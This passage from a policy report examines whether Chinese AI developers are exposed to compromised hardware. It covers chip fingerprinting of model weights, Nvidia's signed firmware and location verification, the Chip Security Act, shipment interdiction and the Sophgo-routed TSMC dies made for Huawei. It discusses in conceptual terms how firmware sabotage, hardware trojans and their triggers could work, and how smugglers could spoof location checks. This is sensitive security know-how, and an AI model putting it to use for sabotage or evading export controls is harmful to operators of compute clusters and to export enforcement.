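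Training changes most of these numbers but can leave some unchanged. A model has a row of weights for each symbol in its vocabulary, and a symbol that never appears in the training data may keep its original row. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce the unchanged numbers, then tested the matches on weights he had kept out of the search. By his calculation, chance alone would produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the weakest of his six main results was 49 standard deviations above it.

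He also ran the software on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A rented GB200 matched all 13 rows he tested from Moonshot's Kimi K3. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

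AMD's MI300X, which has 304 processing units, could also explain the layouts. DePue found that it produces the same ones if its owner switches off all but 148 or 152 units. He ruled this out for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips round some values differently. Of 377 values where the two should disagree, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He couldn't rule it out for the other five models, but a developer would have little apparent reason to disable half of every chip. AMD is also an American designer, so using its chips instead would make little difference to exposure.

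More seriously, the trace identifies the chip that created a model's starting values, which may not be the chip that trained it. According to DePue's report, as quoted in The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, the evidence "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The inference is reasonable because a developer would normally set up a model on the cluster that will train it. The six models are also not six independent runs, since Kimi K3.1-Pro builds on K3.

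DePue's results have had little independent checking so far. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he doesn't name, confirmed them. By 14 November the public code covered only some of the models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* gives some support to the idea that chips leave numerical traces. With full access to a model, its method was 84 to 100 percent accurate at identifying the GPU running it. But it examines a model's outputs, so it doesn't test DePue's method.

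The traces don't show where the chips are either. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) cites an American official who said DeepSeek's Blackwells were probably in Inner Mongolia. *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (Bloomberg, 2025) summarises a report in The Information that smugglers had the chips installed and inspected in foreign data centres, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Nvidia called that account far-fetched. If the account is true, several groups of strangers handled the chips before DeepSeek received them.

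The newest models that DePue checked from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun carry traces of Hopper, the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. The method can't distinguish the H800, which Nvidia sold legally in China, from the restricted H100 and H200. Zhipu's result is consistent with what Wu and colleagues found, because the company can train a small model on domestic chips and still use Nvidia chips for a larger one.

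DePue roughly estimates that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips in total. That is some 30,000 H100-equivalents, or around 1 percent of ChinaTalk's count for the whole country. The estimate covers only final training runs, and DePue has little confidence in it. Even if it is several times too low, a small part of China's chips produced its best models. The national mix of chips is therefore a poor guide to how exposed those models are to compromised hardware.

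### An illustration

A hypothetical developer shows how much the mix of chips depends on smuggling and renting. It has one percent of the legally bought chips in ChinaTalk's count and one percent of the Chinese-designed ones. It also has one percent of the smuggled and rented chips, based on the bottom of ChinaTalk's ranges in the low case and the top in the high case. All the rented chips are American designs. The numbers are in H100-equivalents and do not describe any real company.

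| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Legally bought American chips | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Smuggled American chips | 1,900 | 13,500 |
| Rented American chips | 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Total | 21,500 | 45,100 |
| **American-designed share** | **58%** | **80%** |
| American-designed share without rented chips | 42% | 67% |

American designs supply most of the computing power in both cases if the rented chips are included. If they are excluded, Chinese designs supply most of it in the low case. The American share would be lower for a developer that bought more Ascends than average and higher for one that relied on a foreign cloud.

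The share also depends on whether the chips are used for training or inference. Even in the low case, the developer has 12,500 H100-equivalents of American chips, enough for all its training if it runs inference on the Chinese chips. All its training would then use American-designed chips in both cases. Smuggling and renting would change who had handled the training chips and who controlled the building they were in.

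## Nvidia chips in China and what the United States could build into them

The developers of China's largest models probably still train on American-designed chips, so Nvidia is the foreign supplier that Chinese AI developers most need to trust. China's internet regulator has questioned the company about alleged backdoors, and the US Congress is close to requiring exported AI chips to include a way to show their location. Nobody has published evidence that a backdoor exists. But Nvidia's ordinary control over its chips already gives it more power over them than the proposed law would add.

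### The summons over the H20

In a statement translated by Geopolitechs, the Cyberspace Administration gave two reasons for summoning Nvidia on 31 July 2025. It said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and that unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain itself and submit supporting documents, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025).

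Neither of the regulator's grounds is a finding about the H20. A proposal to require a feature is poor evidence that the feature is already in use. The claim that the technology is mature is half right. Researchers had demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, but the regulator gave no comparable example of remote shutdown.

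Nvidia replied the next day that its products have no backdoors that allow remote access or control (Qian, 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). Its later blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that any hacker who discovered a built-in backdoor could use it. Nvidia also rejected proposals from American policymakers to put kill switches in future chips.

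Neither side published a technical examination of the chip. The regulator could readily have had a laboratory test some H20s, since Chinese companies had bought well over a million of them. Tests might have recorded a chip trying to contact an outside server or found suspicious code in its firmware. The lack of any such result is some evidence against a crude backdoor, but less against a well-hidden trojan. An intelligence service that found a trojan might also prefer to study it quietly.

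Nvidia's evidence was also weak. Its blog post praises independent validation but names no outside laboratory that had checked the H20. Even an honest denial covers only what Nvidia knows, and the company could not rule out a change made by a foundry employee or by someone who opened a crate on the way to the customer.

### Security and industrial policy in Beijing's restrictions

Beijing later restricted purchases of Nvidia chips, and the scope of the restrictions is a better guide to its motives than officials' statements about them. Restrictions meant for security should be strictest where the work is most sensitive, while restrictions meant to help Chinese chipmakers should be strictest where those companies have a product to sell.

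The notices of August 2025 fit the security motive fairly well, since they discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and national security work. The next step fits industrial policy better. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. Officials had reportedly concluded that Chinese chips were now as good as the Nvidia products Washington allowed into China.

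Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese AI chips, and that sites less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones. The rule could be meant to improve security, because state-funded sites may do sensitive work, or to support Chinese chipmakers, because the government can easily steer these sites towards Huawei.

The Financial Times reported that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, also helped turn senior Chinese officials against the H20. Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, which the officials reportedly found insulting.

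None of these measures required private companies to remove the H20s they were already running, a step one would expect if inspectors had found a working backdoor. Beijing's later instruction to keep Nvidia hardware for overseas operations is also odd as a security measure, because a Chinese developer abroad has to trust a foreign data center owner as well as the American chip designer. The instruction makes more sense as a way to reserve the home market for Chinese chips. The restrictions are therefore weak evidence that the H20 has a backdoor, though officials may both sincerely worry about American chips and want to help Huawei.

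### What Nvidia can do without the foundry

A designer can keep a good deal of control over a chip after selling it, without asking the foundry to add anything secret. The designer can use ordinary features of modern processors, most of which exist to protect the owner.

The most powerful mechanism is signed firmware. Nvidia's processors check a digital signature before they run new firmware, and only Nvidia holds the private key needed to sign it. This makes it hard for a hacker to load altered code, but it also stops the chip's owner from replacing Nvidia's code. Nvidia publishes the source code for part of the driver software that runs on the server, but it supplies the firmware inside the chip as a compiled file that outsiders can't easily study.

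If Washington ordered Nvidia to sabotage a Chinese cluster through firmware, Nvidia could write an update that caused occasional arithmetic errors, sign it and release it as a routine fix. The Chinese operator would still have to install it. A suspicious operator could keep the old version and disconnect the cluster from the internet, but would then miss genuine repairs. These precautions would not help against code that Nvidia had put in the firmware before the sale. Such code would need a trigger, such as a date or a pattern in the chip's workload.

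Each recent chip also has an identity key, a secret number stored in its hardware that it can use to prove it is a particular genuine Nvidia product. James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the key needed for location checks is already in the processors. In principle, Nvidia could also use chips' identities to make firmware behave differently on selected chips. That would help an attacker target particular customers, provided somebody knew which chips each customer had received.

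A location check combines the chip's identity key with a timing measurement. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the time from sending the message to receiving the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can't be farther away than light travels in half that time. If the server gets the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within about 750 kilometres.

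For example, an official might want to know whether a chip registered in Johor, Malaysia, has gone to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A signal from a landmark in Johor would need at least 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return. If the reply arrives in 5 milliseconds, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A reply after 30 milliseconds proves little, because a slow network in Johor could cause the same delay. No reply might mean that the chip is in China or switched off.

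The check also works only if nobody has extracted the key. A smuggler with a copy could keep a computer in Johor that responds in place of the chip.

This would be cheap to set up. IAPS, whose estimates Transformer cites, estimates that the firmware update would cost less than $1 million. It also estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

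The third feature is telemetry, the operating data that a chip produces, such as its temperature, power use and how heavily it is being used. Operators need it to find faulty hardware. If they send it to Nvidia, Nvidia can learn when a large training run is under way, although the data doesn't contain the model's weights.

### Fleet Intelligence and rented chips

Nvidia has combined these features in Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026. An operator installs a small software agent on each server. The agent collects telemetry and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The agent can read data but not change settings, and its source code is public, so an operator can check what it sends. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia's two newest generations, the system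 also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is genuine, but it doesn't do this for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and H200.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. They would use the software to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* (Moran, 2026) names Australia's IREN and the Dutch company Nebius as two that the rule could affect. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites in person. Fleet Intelligence is software, although TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* in one place describes the requirement as a hardware installation.

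Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, and TechRadar found no enforcement procedure or penalties. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool judges location partly by communication delays, though TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not explained how audits will verify it. The system so far covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News. Even if 100,000 of them were B200s, they would amount to only about 1 percent of the computing power Nvidia is producing in 2026.

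The location check itself changes little for a Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. The check can reveal that a cloud company has quietly sent its servers on to China, but an auditor needs the company's customer records to identify a Chinese customer who logs in from Shenzhen.

New American rules deal with those customers. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* reports that since 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to data centres that serve countries not allowed to buy them. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and that Nvidia plans to apply them worldwide. Nvidia also wants Congress to give the rules explicit legal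 authority. The rules and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool could close much of a channel that may supply around a million H100-equivalents. Developers that lost access would suffer from their supply dependence, but they would be less exposed to hardware compromise because they would no longer be training on American chips in data centres run by others.

Developers that keep renting will have less control over monitoring than an owner would, because the cloud company installs the agent and the customer may be unable to inspect it or block its traffic. If the agent works as Nvidia describes, Nvidia could learn how heavily a developer is using the chips but would not receive that developer's training data or model. A cloud operator that wanted to spy on a customer would already have better ways to do it.

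A smuggled cluster in China would probably not run Fleet Intelligence at all, since its owner has every reason to refuse.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to put location checks into law. As introduced in May 2025, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require chips to have location verification mechanisms. In March 2026, the semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially infeasible, according to Infobae.

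Later drafts are more flexible. The fullest is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, proposed adding to the annual defence bill in June. Under his text, Commerce must require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. The countries of concern include all those under an American arms embargo, which covers China. The mechanism can take several forms:

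- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site;
- regular statements from a trusted company, normally one based in the United States, that it still controls all its chips;
- signals to a landmark server, using software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce finds convincing.

The text permits signals but does not require them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, has described it as a way to tag every chip that leaves the country, but her description is stronger than the June wording. Commerce may still choose signals. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found them to be the cheapest option, and MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade.

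Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. But the text does not ban these measures, and it leaves Commerce's powers under other export laws intact.

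The text also provides for a second stage. Within two years of enactment, and each year for three years after that, Commerce would have to consider stronger mechanisms, including ways to prevent the "unauthorized use" of chips, and could then require some of them. A Chinese buyer could reasonably worry that this stage would lead towards remote disabling, even though the same limits on what the Act directs apply to it. Commerce would, however, have to give priority to reducing cybersecurity risks and study whether any new mechanism would create vulnerabilities.

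The Act's requirements don't apply to chips in the United States or to foundries that make chips to other companies' designs. The Act therefore wouldn't require TSMC to add any circuits, and designers such as Nvidia would do most of the work.

A House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July, reporters learned that Senate leaders would put the Act in their defence bill, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) confirms that the bill included it by November.

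In early December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill negotiated by the two chambers. Eastland, who reported this for Bloomberg, wrote that the bill's text was not yet public and that Congress had not yet passed it. Her sources said negotiators had made only minimal changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

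If it does so at the end of 2026 with the June deadlines, Commerce will have to report on possible mechanisms by about July 2027, propose rules by about September and impose the location requirement by the end of that year. The final bill is also due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access from China to advanced chips abroad. China may therefore receive few new chips that the requirement could cover.

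### Foster's licence check

Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would let officials find out where a chip is but not switch it off. He wants to go further and, according to Infobae, will propose his licence check in a separate bill next year. He had described a similar idea to Reuters in May 2025, before the summons over the H20, so it may have been one of the Chinese regulator's concerns.

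He has not published a text, but one plausible design would use the same features as a location check. A licensing office would sign a digital permit for a specific chip, valid for perhaps three months. The chip's firmware would check the signature and the date, and the chip would not work normally without a current permit. Officials could stop a cluster without sending a shutdown signal, by declining to renew its permits and letting them expire.

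Expiring permits would be a publicly known control function with the same effect as a kill switch. Disconnecting the cluster wouldn't help its owner, because the permit would still expire. The signing key would also become a valuable target. If American clusters had to use the same permits, a Chinese spy who stole the key or disabled the licensing system might be able to interfere with clusters in the United States. Exempting American clusters would remove that danger, but the function would then work only against foreigners.

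### Who handles the chips on the way

Besides Nvidia's control over its designs, the route that licensed H200s take to China could also give Washington access to them. The Commerce Department's rules of January 2026 require an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the chips' performance before they can go to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they first have to cross the Pacific and pass through American customs.

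The route therefore gives American agencies a chance to open crates they know are bound for China, though there is no public sign that any has done so. If the laboratory tests only samples, most of the chips would never reach it, but they would still pass through customs. An agency could change parts on a circuit board, or it could load altered firmware if it had Nvidia's signature or knew of a flaw in the signature check. Very few licensed H200s have reached China, so few Chinese clusters could contain chips that took this route.

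Smuggled chips are more numerous and pass through more hands. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that a shell company or distributor typically imports them legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and sends them on to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. The final buyer may have no way to contact the first importer, which has often disappeared by then.

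A buyer could check whether the firmware on a smuggled chip still has a valid Nvidia signature. This would expose a careless alteration by a dealer, but not one that Nvidia had signed. If the check requires an online query to Nvidia about the chip, the query could reveal that somebody in China is using it. The firmware of the management controller and other parts of the server would need separate checks.

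Reuters reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that American authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to end up in China. The servers came from Dell and Supermicro and contained Nvidia and AMD chips. A person involved in the supply chain said that one 2024 shipment had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Another source said they had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers.

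If Reuters' sources are right, American investigators have picked out individual shipments and hidden devices in them. This matters more to Chinese owners than anything in the Cyberspace Administration's statement. But the sources described devices for locating servers, not for reading their data or disrupting their work, and they didn't claim that anyone had altered a chip. The resellers' discoveries suggest that a buyer who opens the server has a fair chance of finding such a device.

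The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, has gone further with other equipment. In an internal document from June 2010, an NSA manager described how staff intercepted network equipment being shipped to surveillance targets, installed implants that would send signals back to the agency, then repacked the equipment and sent it on. Edward Snowden leaked the document, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in 2014. Accompanying photographs show staff opening a box marked with the name of Cisco, the American network equipment maker.

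The NSA document is good evidence that an American agency has compromised hardware in transit, but much weaker evidence about AI chips. A router connects a network to the outside world, so an implant in one has an obvious way to send data out, while an implant in an accelerator deep inside a cluster does not. The closest equivalent to a router in an AI cluster would be a network card or a management controller, and a spy with access to the shipment would probably choose one of those over the accelerator.

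The document also shows why a manufacturer's assurances have limited value, since nothing in it indicates that Cisco knew what the agency was doing. Cisco later said that it shipped some sensitive customers' equipment to unrelated addresses so that an interceptor would not know who had ordered it. Smuggling chips through shell companies has a similar effect.

### Whether a disclosed function is a backdoor

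Nvidia has distinguished backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as a tool for finding a lost phone. Its new requirement for neoclouds weakens that distinction. The cloud company still knows about the software, but if it refuses the software, it can't expect Nvidia to keep supplying chips on the same terms.

A Chinese critic could go further and argue that an owner who can't remove a function is in the power of anyone else who holds its key, whether or not the function is public. Nvidia's blog post inadvertently supports this argument. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to recover users' keys, as an example of a failed backdoor. The government had announced this feature publicly, so if it was a backdoor, disclosure alone doesn't make a function acceptable.

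The best reply is that functions differ in what they let the other party do. The Clipper Chip would have let officials read private messages. A location check shows them that a chip is within a certain distance of a server, and Transformer notes that it doesn't reveal the chip's exact location or the data it is processing. An owner who knows about a function can also monitor its traffic, put the chip behind a firewall or decline to buy it. Owners can't deliberately take these steps against a trojan they don't know about.

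| Function | Status | What an outside party gains | What the chip's owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | Already in Nvidia's chips | Nvidia decides which firmware can run | Refuse updates |
| Fleet Intelligence | Nvidia will require it of foreign neoclouds | Chip identity, location and operating data | Inspect the agent's code |
| Location signal | The Chip Security Act would permit it | A limit on how far away the chip can be | Disconnect, which auditors may notice |
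| Licence check | Foster plans a bill | The power to stop the chip from working normally | Very little |

The reply is convincing for location signals and fairly convincing for Fleet Intelligence. It is unconvincing for the licence check, which is meant to take control away from the owner. The licence check would not be a hardware compromise, since everyone would know about it, but a Chinese company would be sensible to avoid any chip that had one.

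Nvidia openly signs its firmware, mainly for good security reasons. But the ability to sign any firmware gives Nvidia more power than a location signal would, because Nvidia could add a location check, or something worse, whether or not Congress passes a law. For a Chinese owner, this is a bigger risk than the Chip Security Act.

The Act could still increase exposure indirectly. Anyone who tampered with the firmware for Nvidia's standard chips now would endanger American clusters as well as Chinese ones. The Act exempts chips in the United States and lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions. If Nvidia wrote separate firmware for exported chips in response, a hidden change to that version would not affect American clusters, just as a change to the H20's firmware would not have. Nvidia could reduce this risk by shipping the same firmware everywhere, with a visible setting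 that turns on the location function for exports.

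## Ascend dies made by TSMC

Nvidia can change how its chips behave after selling them because it signs their firmware, but TSMC can't do this to Huawei's Ascend chips because their firmware comes from Huawei. Anyone using TSMC to compromise an Ascend chip therefore had to do it while TSMC was making the logic die. For most of the period when TSMC made these dies, its records listed a different customer.

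### From open customer to hidden one

TSMC openly made chips for Huawei, including the first Ascend 910 in 2019, until mid-September 2020. New American rules then barred foundries from using American technology to make chips for Huawei without a licence, and TSMC's factories depend on that technology.

Huawei regained access to TSMC through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer allied with Bitmain, a supplier of cryptocurrency-mining hardware. Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report that TechSpot summarises. The US House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in a letter that the deliveries took place in 2023 and 2024 and that Sophgo ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products.

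The scheme came to light in October 2024, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to analyze them, found a TSMC die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. Reuters' sources said the die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the American government.

In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or better to China if they could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal (2025). The US government put Sophgo, which had denied doing business with Huawei, on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

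### The billion-dollar penalty

Many accounts say that the United States fined TSMC $1 billion. It apparently hadn't done so by August 2026.

Reuters reported on 8 April 2025, citing two unnamed people, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the investigation. Export law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so a maximum fine of $1 billion would imply sales of about $500 million. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* noted at the time that the government had taken no official action. The Commerce Department usually starts by sending the company a proposed charging letter with a list of the violations and a calculation of the fine, and the company has 30 days to respond.

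Eight days after the Reuters report, SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". By October, Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* had referred to the fine in the past tense without giving a source.

Later evidence suggests that TSMC has not been fined a billion dollars. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegal shipments to SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023, so a billion-dollar fine for TSMC would have put Applied Materials third. In its letter of August 2026, the House committee still called TSMC's penalty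 "potential".

BIS also publicises much smaller cases. BIS (2026) announced in June 2026 that the German company Bosch would pay $36 million over shipments to Huawei. Those shipments had ended in September 2024, so a wait of nearly two years doesn't by itself suggest that Washington has quietly decided not to penalise TSMC.

### What the teardowns found

TechInsights later examined the Ascend 910C, which combines two 910B dies in one package. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October 2025 that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, along with South Korean memory. TSMC replied that the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had analysed a year earlier and not "a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", according to Bloomberg. If TSMC is right, the 910C is evidence of the old stock rather than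 a new leak.

To find out who made a die, analysts usually remove the package and photograph the bare silicon. They look for printed marks, but these can mislead because the designer can choose what to print. The die's structure is better evidence, because a company can't make one foundry's transistors look like another's. Analysts cut through the die and use an electron microscope to measure the spacing of its transistors and wires and the shape of its memory cells, then compare the measurements with those of chips whose maker they know.

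The teardowns are strong evidence about the chips that TechInsights opened, but weaker evidence about the rest. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, reports that all the 910Bs and 910Cs obtained by the American government, TechInsights and others contained TSMC dies. It doesn't give the number of chips. Even if ten randomly chosen chips all had TSMC dies, about a quarter of Huawei's output could still contain dies from another manufacturer. The samples also weren't random, because investigators took what they could get.

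### How many dies Huawei got, and how many are left

Patel, Nishball and Xie estimate that TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei through Sophgo. They connect this to about $500 million of 7 nm wafers but don't publish a breakdown of prices and yields. 3DTested reports that Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, also estimates about 3 million. In its letter, the House committee refers to "millions" of dies and repeats the $500 million figure, but the footnotes cite SemiAnalysis, so the letter isn't independent confirmation. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Patel said he hadn't been able to personally validate a report that Huawei had received over $500 million of wafers.

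A rough calculation suggests that the two figures, $500 million and 2.9 million dies, are consistent. If a 7 nm wafer cost $10,000, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers. Each die measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, and a standard wafer has room for about 80, so 50,000 wafers would hold about 4 million dies. If 2.9 million of them worked, the yield was roughly 73 percent, which is plausible for a mature process, though a different wafer price would imply a different yield.

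Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies could make at most 1.45 million 910Cs, before any packaging losses. Huawei also used the dies in 910Bs, which take one each. Patel, Nishball and Xie allocate the dies to 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which uses all 2.9 million.

Production estimates give some idea of how quickly Huawei has been using the stock. The chip numbers below come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025), so those for 2025 are partly a forecast. According to the report, most of the 2024 units were 910Bs. The low figure for that year assumes all of them were, and the high figure assumes only half were.

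| Production | Chips | Dies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly 910B | 507,000 | 507,000–760,000 |
| 2025, 910B | 152,000 | 152,000 |
| 2025, 910C | 653,000 | 1,306,000 |
| **Total** | **1,312,000** | **about 2.0–2.2 million** |

If all these dies had come from TSMC, Huawei would have started 2026 with about 700,000 to 900,000 left. SMIC made some of them, so more TSMC dies would remain, but packaging failures would reduce that number. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take 860,000 dies and, in its model, use up the stock during the year. SemiAnalysis forecast that the stock would run out by about June. There is no public inventory, but by late 2026 Huawei probably had few TSMC dies left in storage. Most of the TSMC dies are now in working Ascend chips.

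The end of deliveries was a serious supply problem for Huawei, since Patel, Kourabi and colleagues think its Ascend production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the stock of TSMC dies. Whether any of the dies might have been altered is a separate question.

### Could anyone at the foundry have targeted Huawei?

TSMC certainly had the access, since a foundry needs the full layout to make a die. The American government also has ways to put pressure on the company, which relies on American technology and, according to its annual report for 2025, has agreements with the Commerce Department for up to $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona factories. The government therefore had the leverage to ask for a favour, but this isn't evidence that it asked.

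The main reason to doubt that anyone tampered with the dies is that the order was in Sophgo's name. An attacker who wanted to damage Huawei would have had no reason to pick out this design unless they learned, while TSMC was still making the dies, that Huawei was the real buyer. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and it often doesn't deal with the company that ends up using a chip. For example, it makes phone chips for Qualcomm and MediaTek that go into phones from Xiaomi and others (Taipei Times, 2025).

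Timing makes this harder still. Suppose that TSMC delivered the dies evenly over 18 months, and that an attacker who discovered the truth needed six months to design a change, make new masks and get the first altered wafers through the factory. An attacker who found out a year before production stopped could have altered the last six months' output, or about 970,000 dies, but one who found out only from the teardown in October 2024 would have been too late to alter any.

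This argument has weak points, though. Somebody at TSMC might have recognised the design, because the company had made Huawei's Ascend chips until 2020 and few products use a die as large as 665 square millimetres. Sophgo was also a sizeable customer. TSMC's ten largest customers provided 78 percent of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, which leaves an average of about $51 million for each of the others. If Sophgo bought $500 million of wafers over two years, it spent $250 million a year, about five times that average. According to Tweakers, an analyst told Reuters that the risk of the technology reaching a company like Huawei had been too high.

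But a foundry mainly checks whether it can manufacture a layout, and it has little commercial reason to ask whose earlier work the layout resembles. TSMC also had a strong reason to stop if it did recognise the design, because supplying Huawei knowingly would have been a much more serious offence than doing so unknowingly. An engineer who noticed the resemblance could still have told an intelligence service instead of a manager.

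Alternatively, a government may have known before TechInsights did. American agencies watch Huawei closely, and an informant at Sophgo could have told them about the orders. An agency that found out would have had to choose between stopping them and exploiting them.

To exploit the dies, the agency would have had to let nearly two million of them reach Huawei in the hope of disabling or spying on them later. That would have been a large sacrifice, because Washington's export controls were meant to keep chips like these from Huawei. After the teardown, the government cut off the supply, blacklisted Sophgo and investigated TSMC, which suggests that the news surprised officials. This isn't conclusive, because the Commerce Department might not have known about an intelligence operation and could hardly have let deliveries continue once the story was public.

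The third and most serious weak point is that the attacker may not have needed to know the dies were for Huawei. Sophgo's name hid how valuable the target was, but Sophgo was openly a Chinese company, and anyone who understood the layout could see a large processor suited to AI. An agency that wanted a way into Chinese AI clusters in general could have altered the die knowing only this. It wouldn't have needed a second set of masks, since every die of this design was for the same customer, and there was little risk of harming American clusters.

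Even so, an agency would probably have preferred a better-known target, since few people would have guessed that a company associated with cryptocurrency mining was about to supply most of China's leading AI chips.

Nobody has publicly reported tampering in the Ascend dies that TSMC made. That is only modest evidence that no tampering occurred, because the published teardown findings are about who made the parts. A firm can measure enough transistors to identify a factory without looking for a small added circuit. Huawei could look for one by comparing the dies with its reference layout, but it hasn't published such a comparison. Announcing a discovery would also be awkward for Huawei, because it would have to discuss dies it wasn't allowed to buy.

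### What an altered die could do

An attacker who altered the dies would still need a way to trigger the change without a firmware update. An attacker using a timer would have had to set it in 2023 or 2024, before knowing when Huawei would package the die or who would buy the chip.

The attacker could instead make the die respond to a particular pattern in its data. Chinese developers seem to use Ascend chips mostly for inference, so an outsider could send text to a model running on one. But the software turns that text into numbers and divides the work among many chips. Someone designing the trojan years earlier would have had to predict which numbers would reach the altered circuit. Such a trigger is conceivable, but it would be very hard to make reliable.

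Stealing data would be even harder, because a logic die, like a memory stack, would need a second compromised part to send data out of the cluster. An attacker could carry out sabotage with the die alone, but would gain less than from an altered Nvidia chip, because Chinese developers still seem to do most of their largest training runs on Nvidia hardware.

### Buying through an intermediary

Sophgo's involvement made Huawei safer by keeping its name from the people who made the dies. But it also made Huawei less safe, because Huawei gave up much of a normal customer's ability to check on a supplier.

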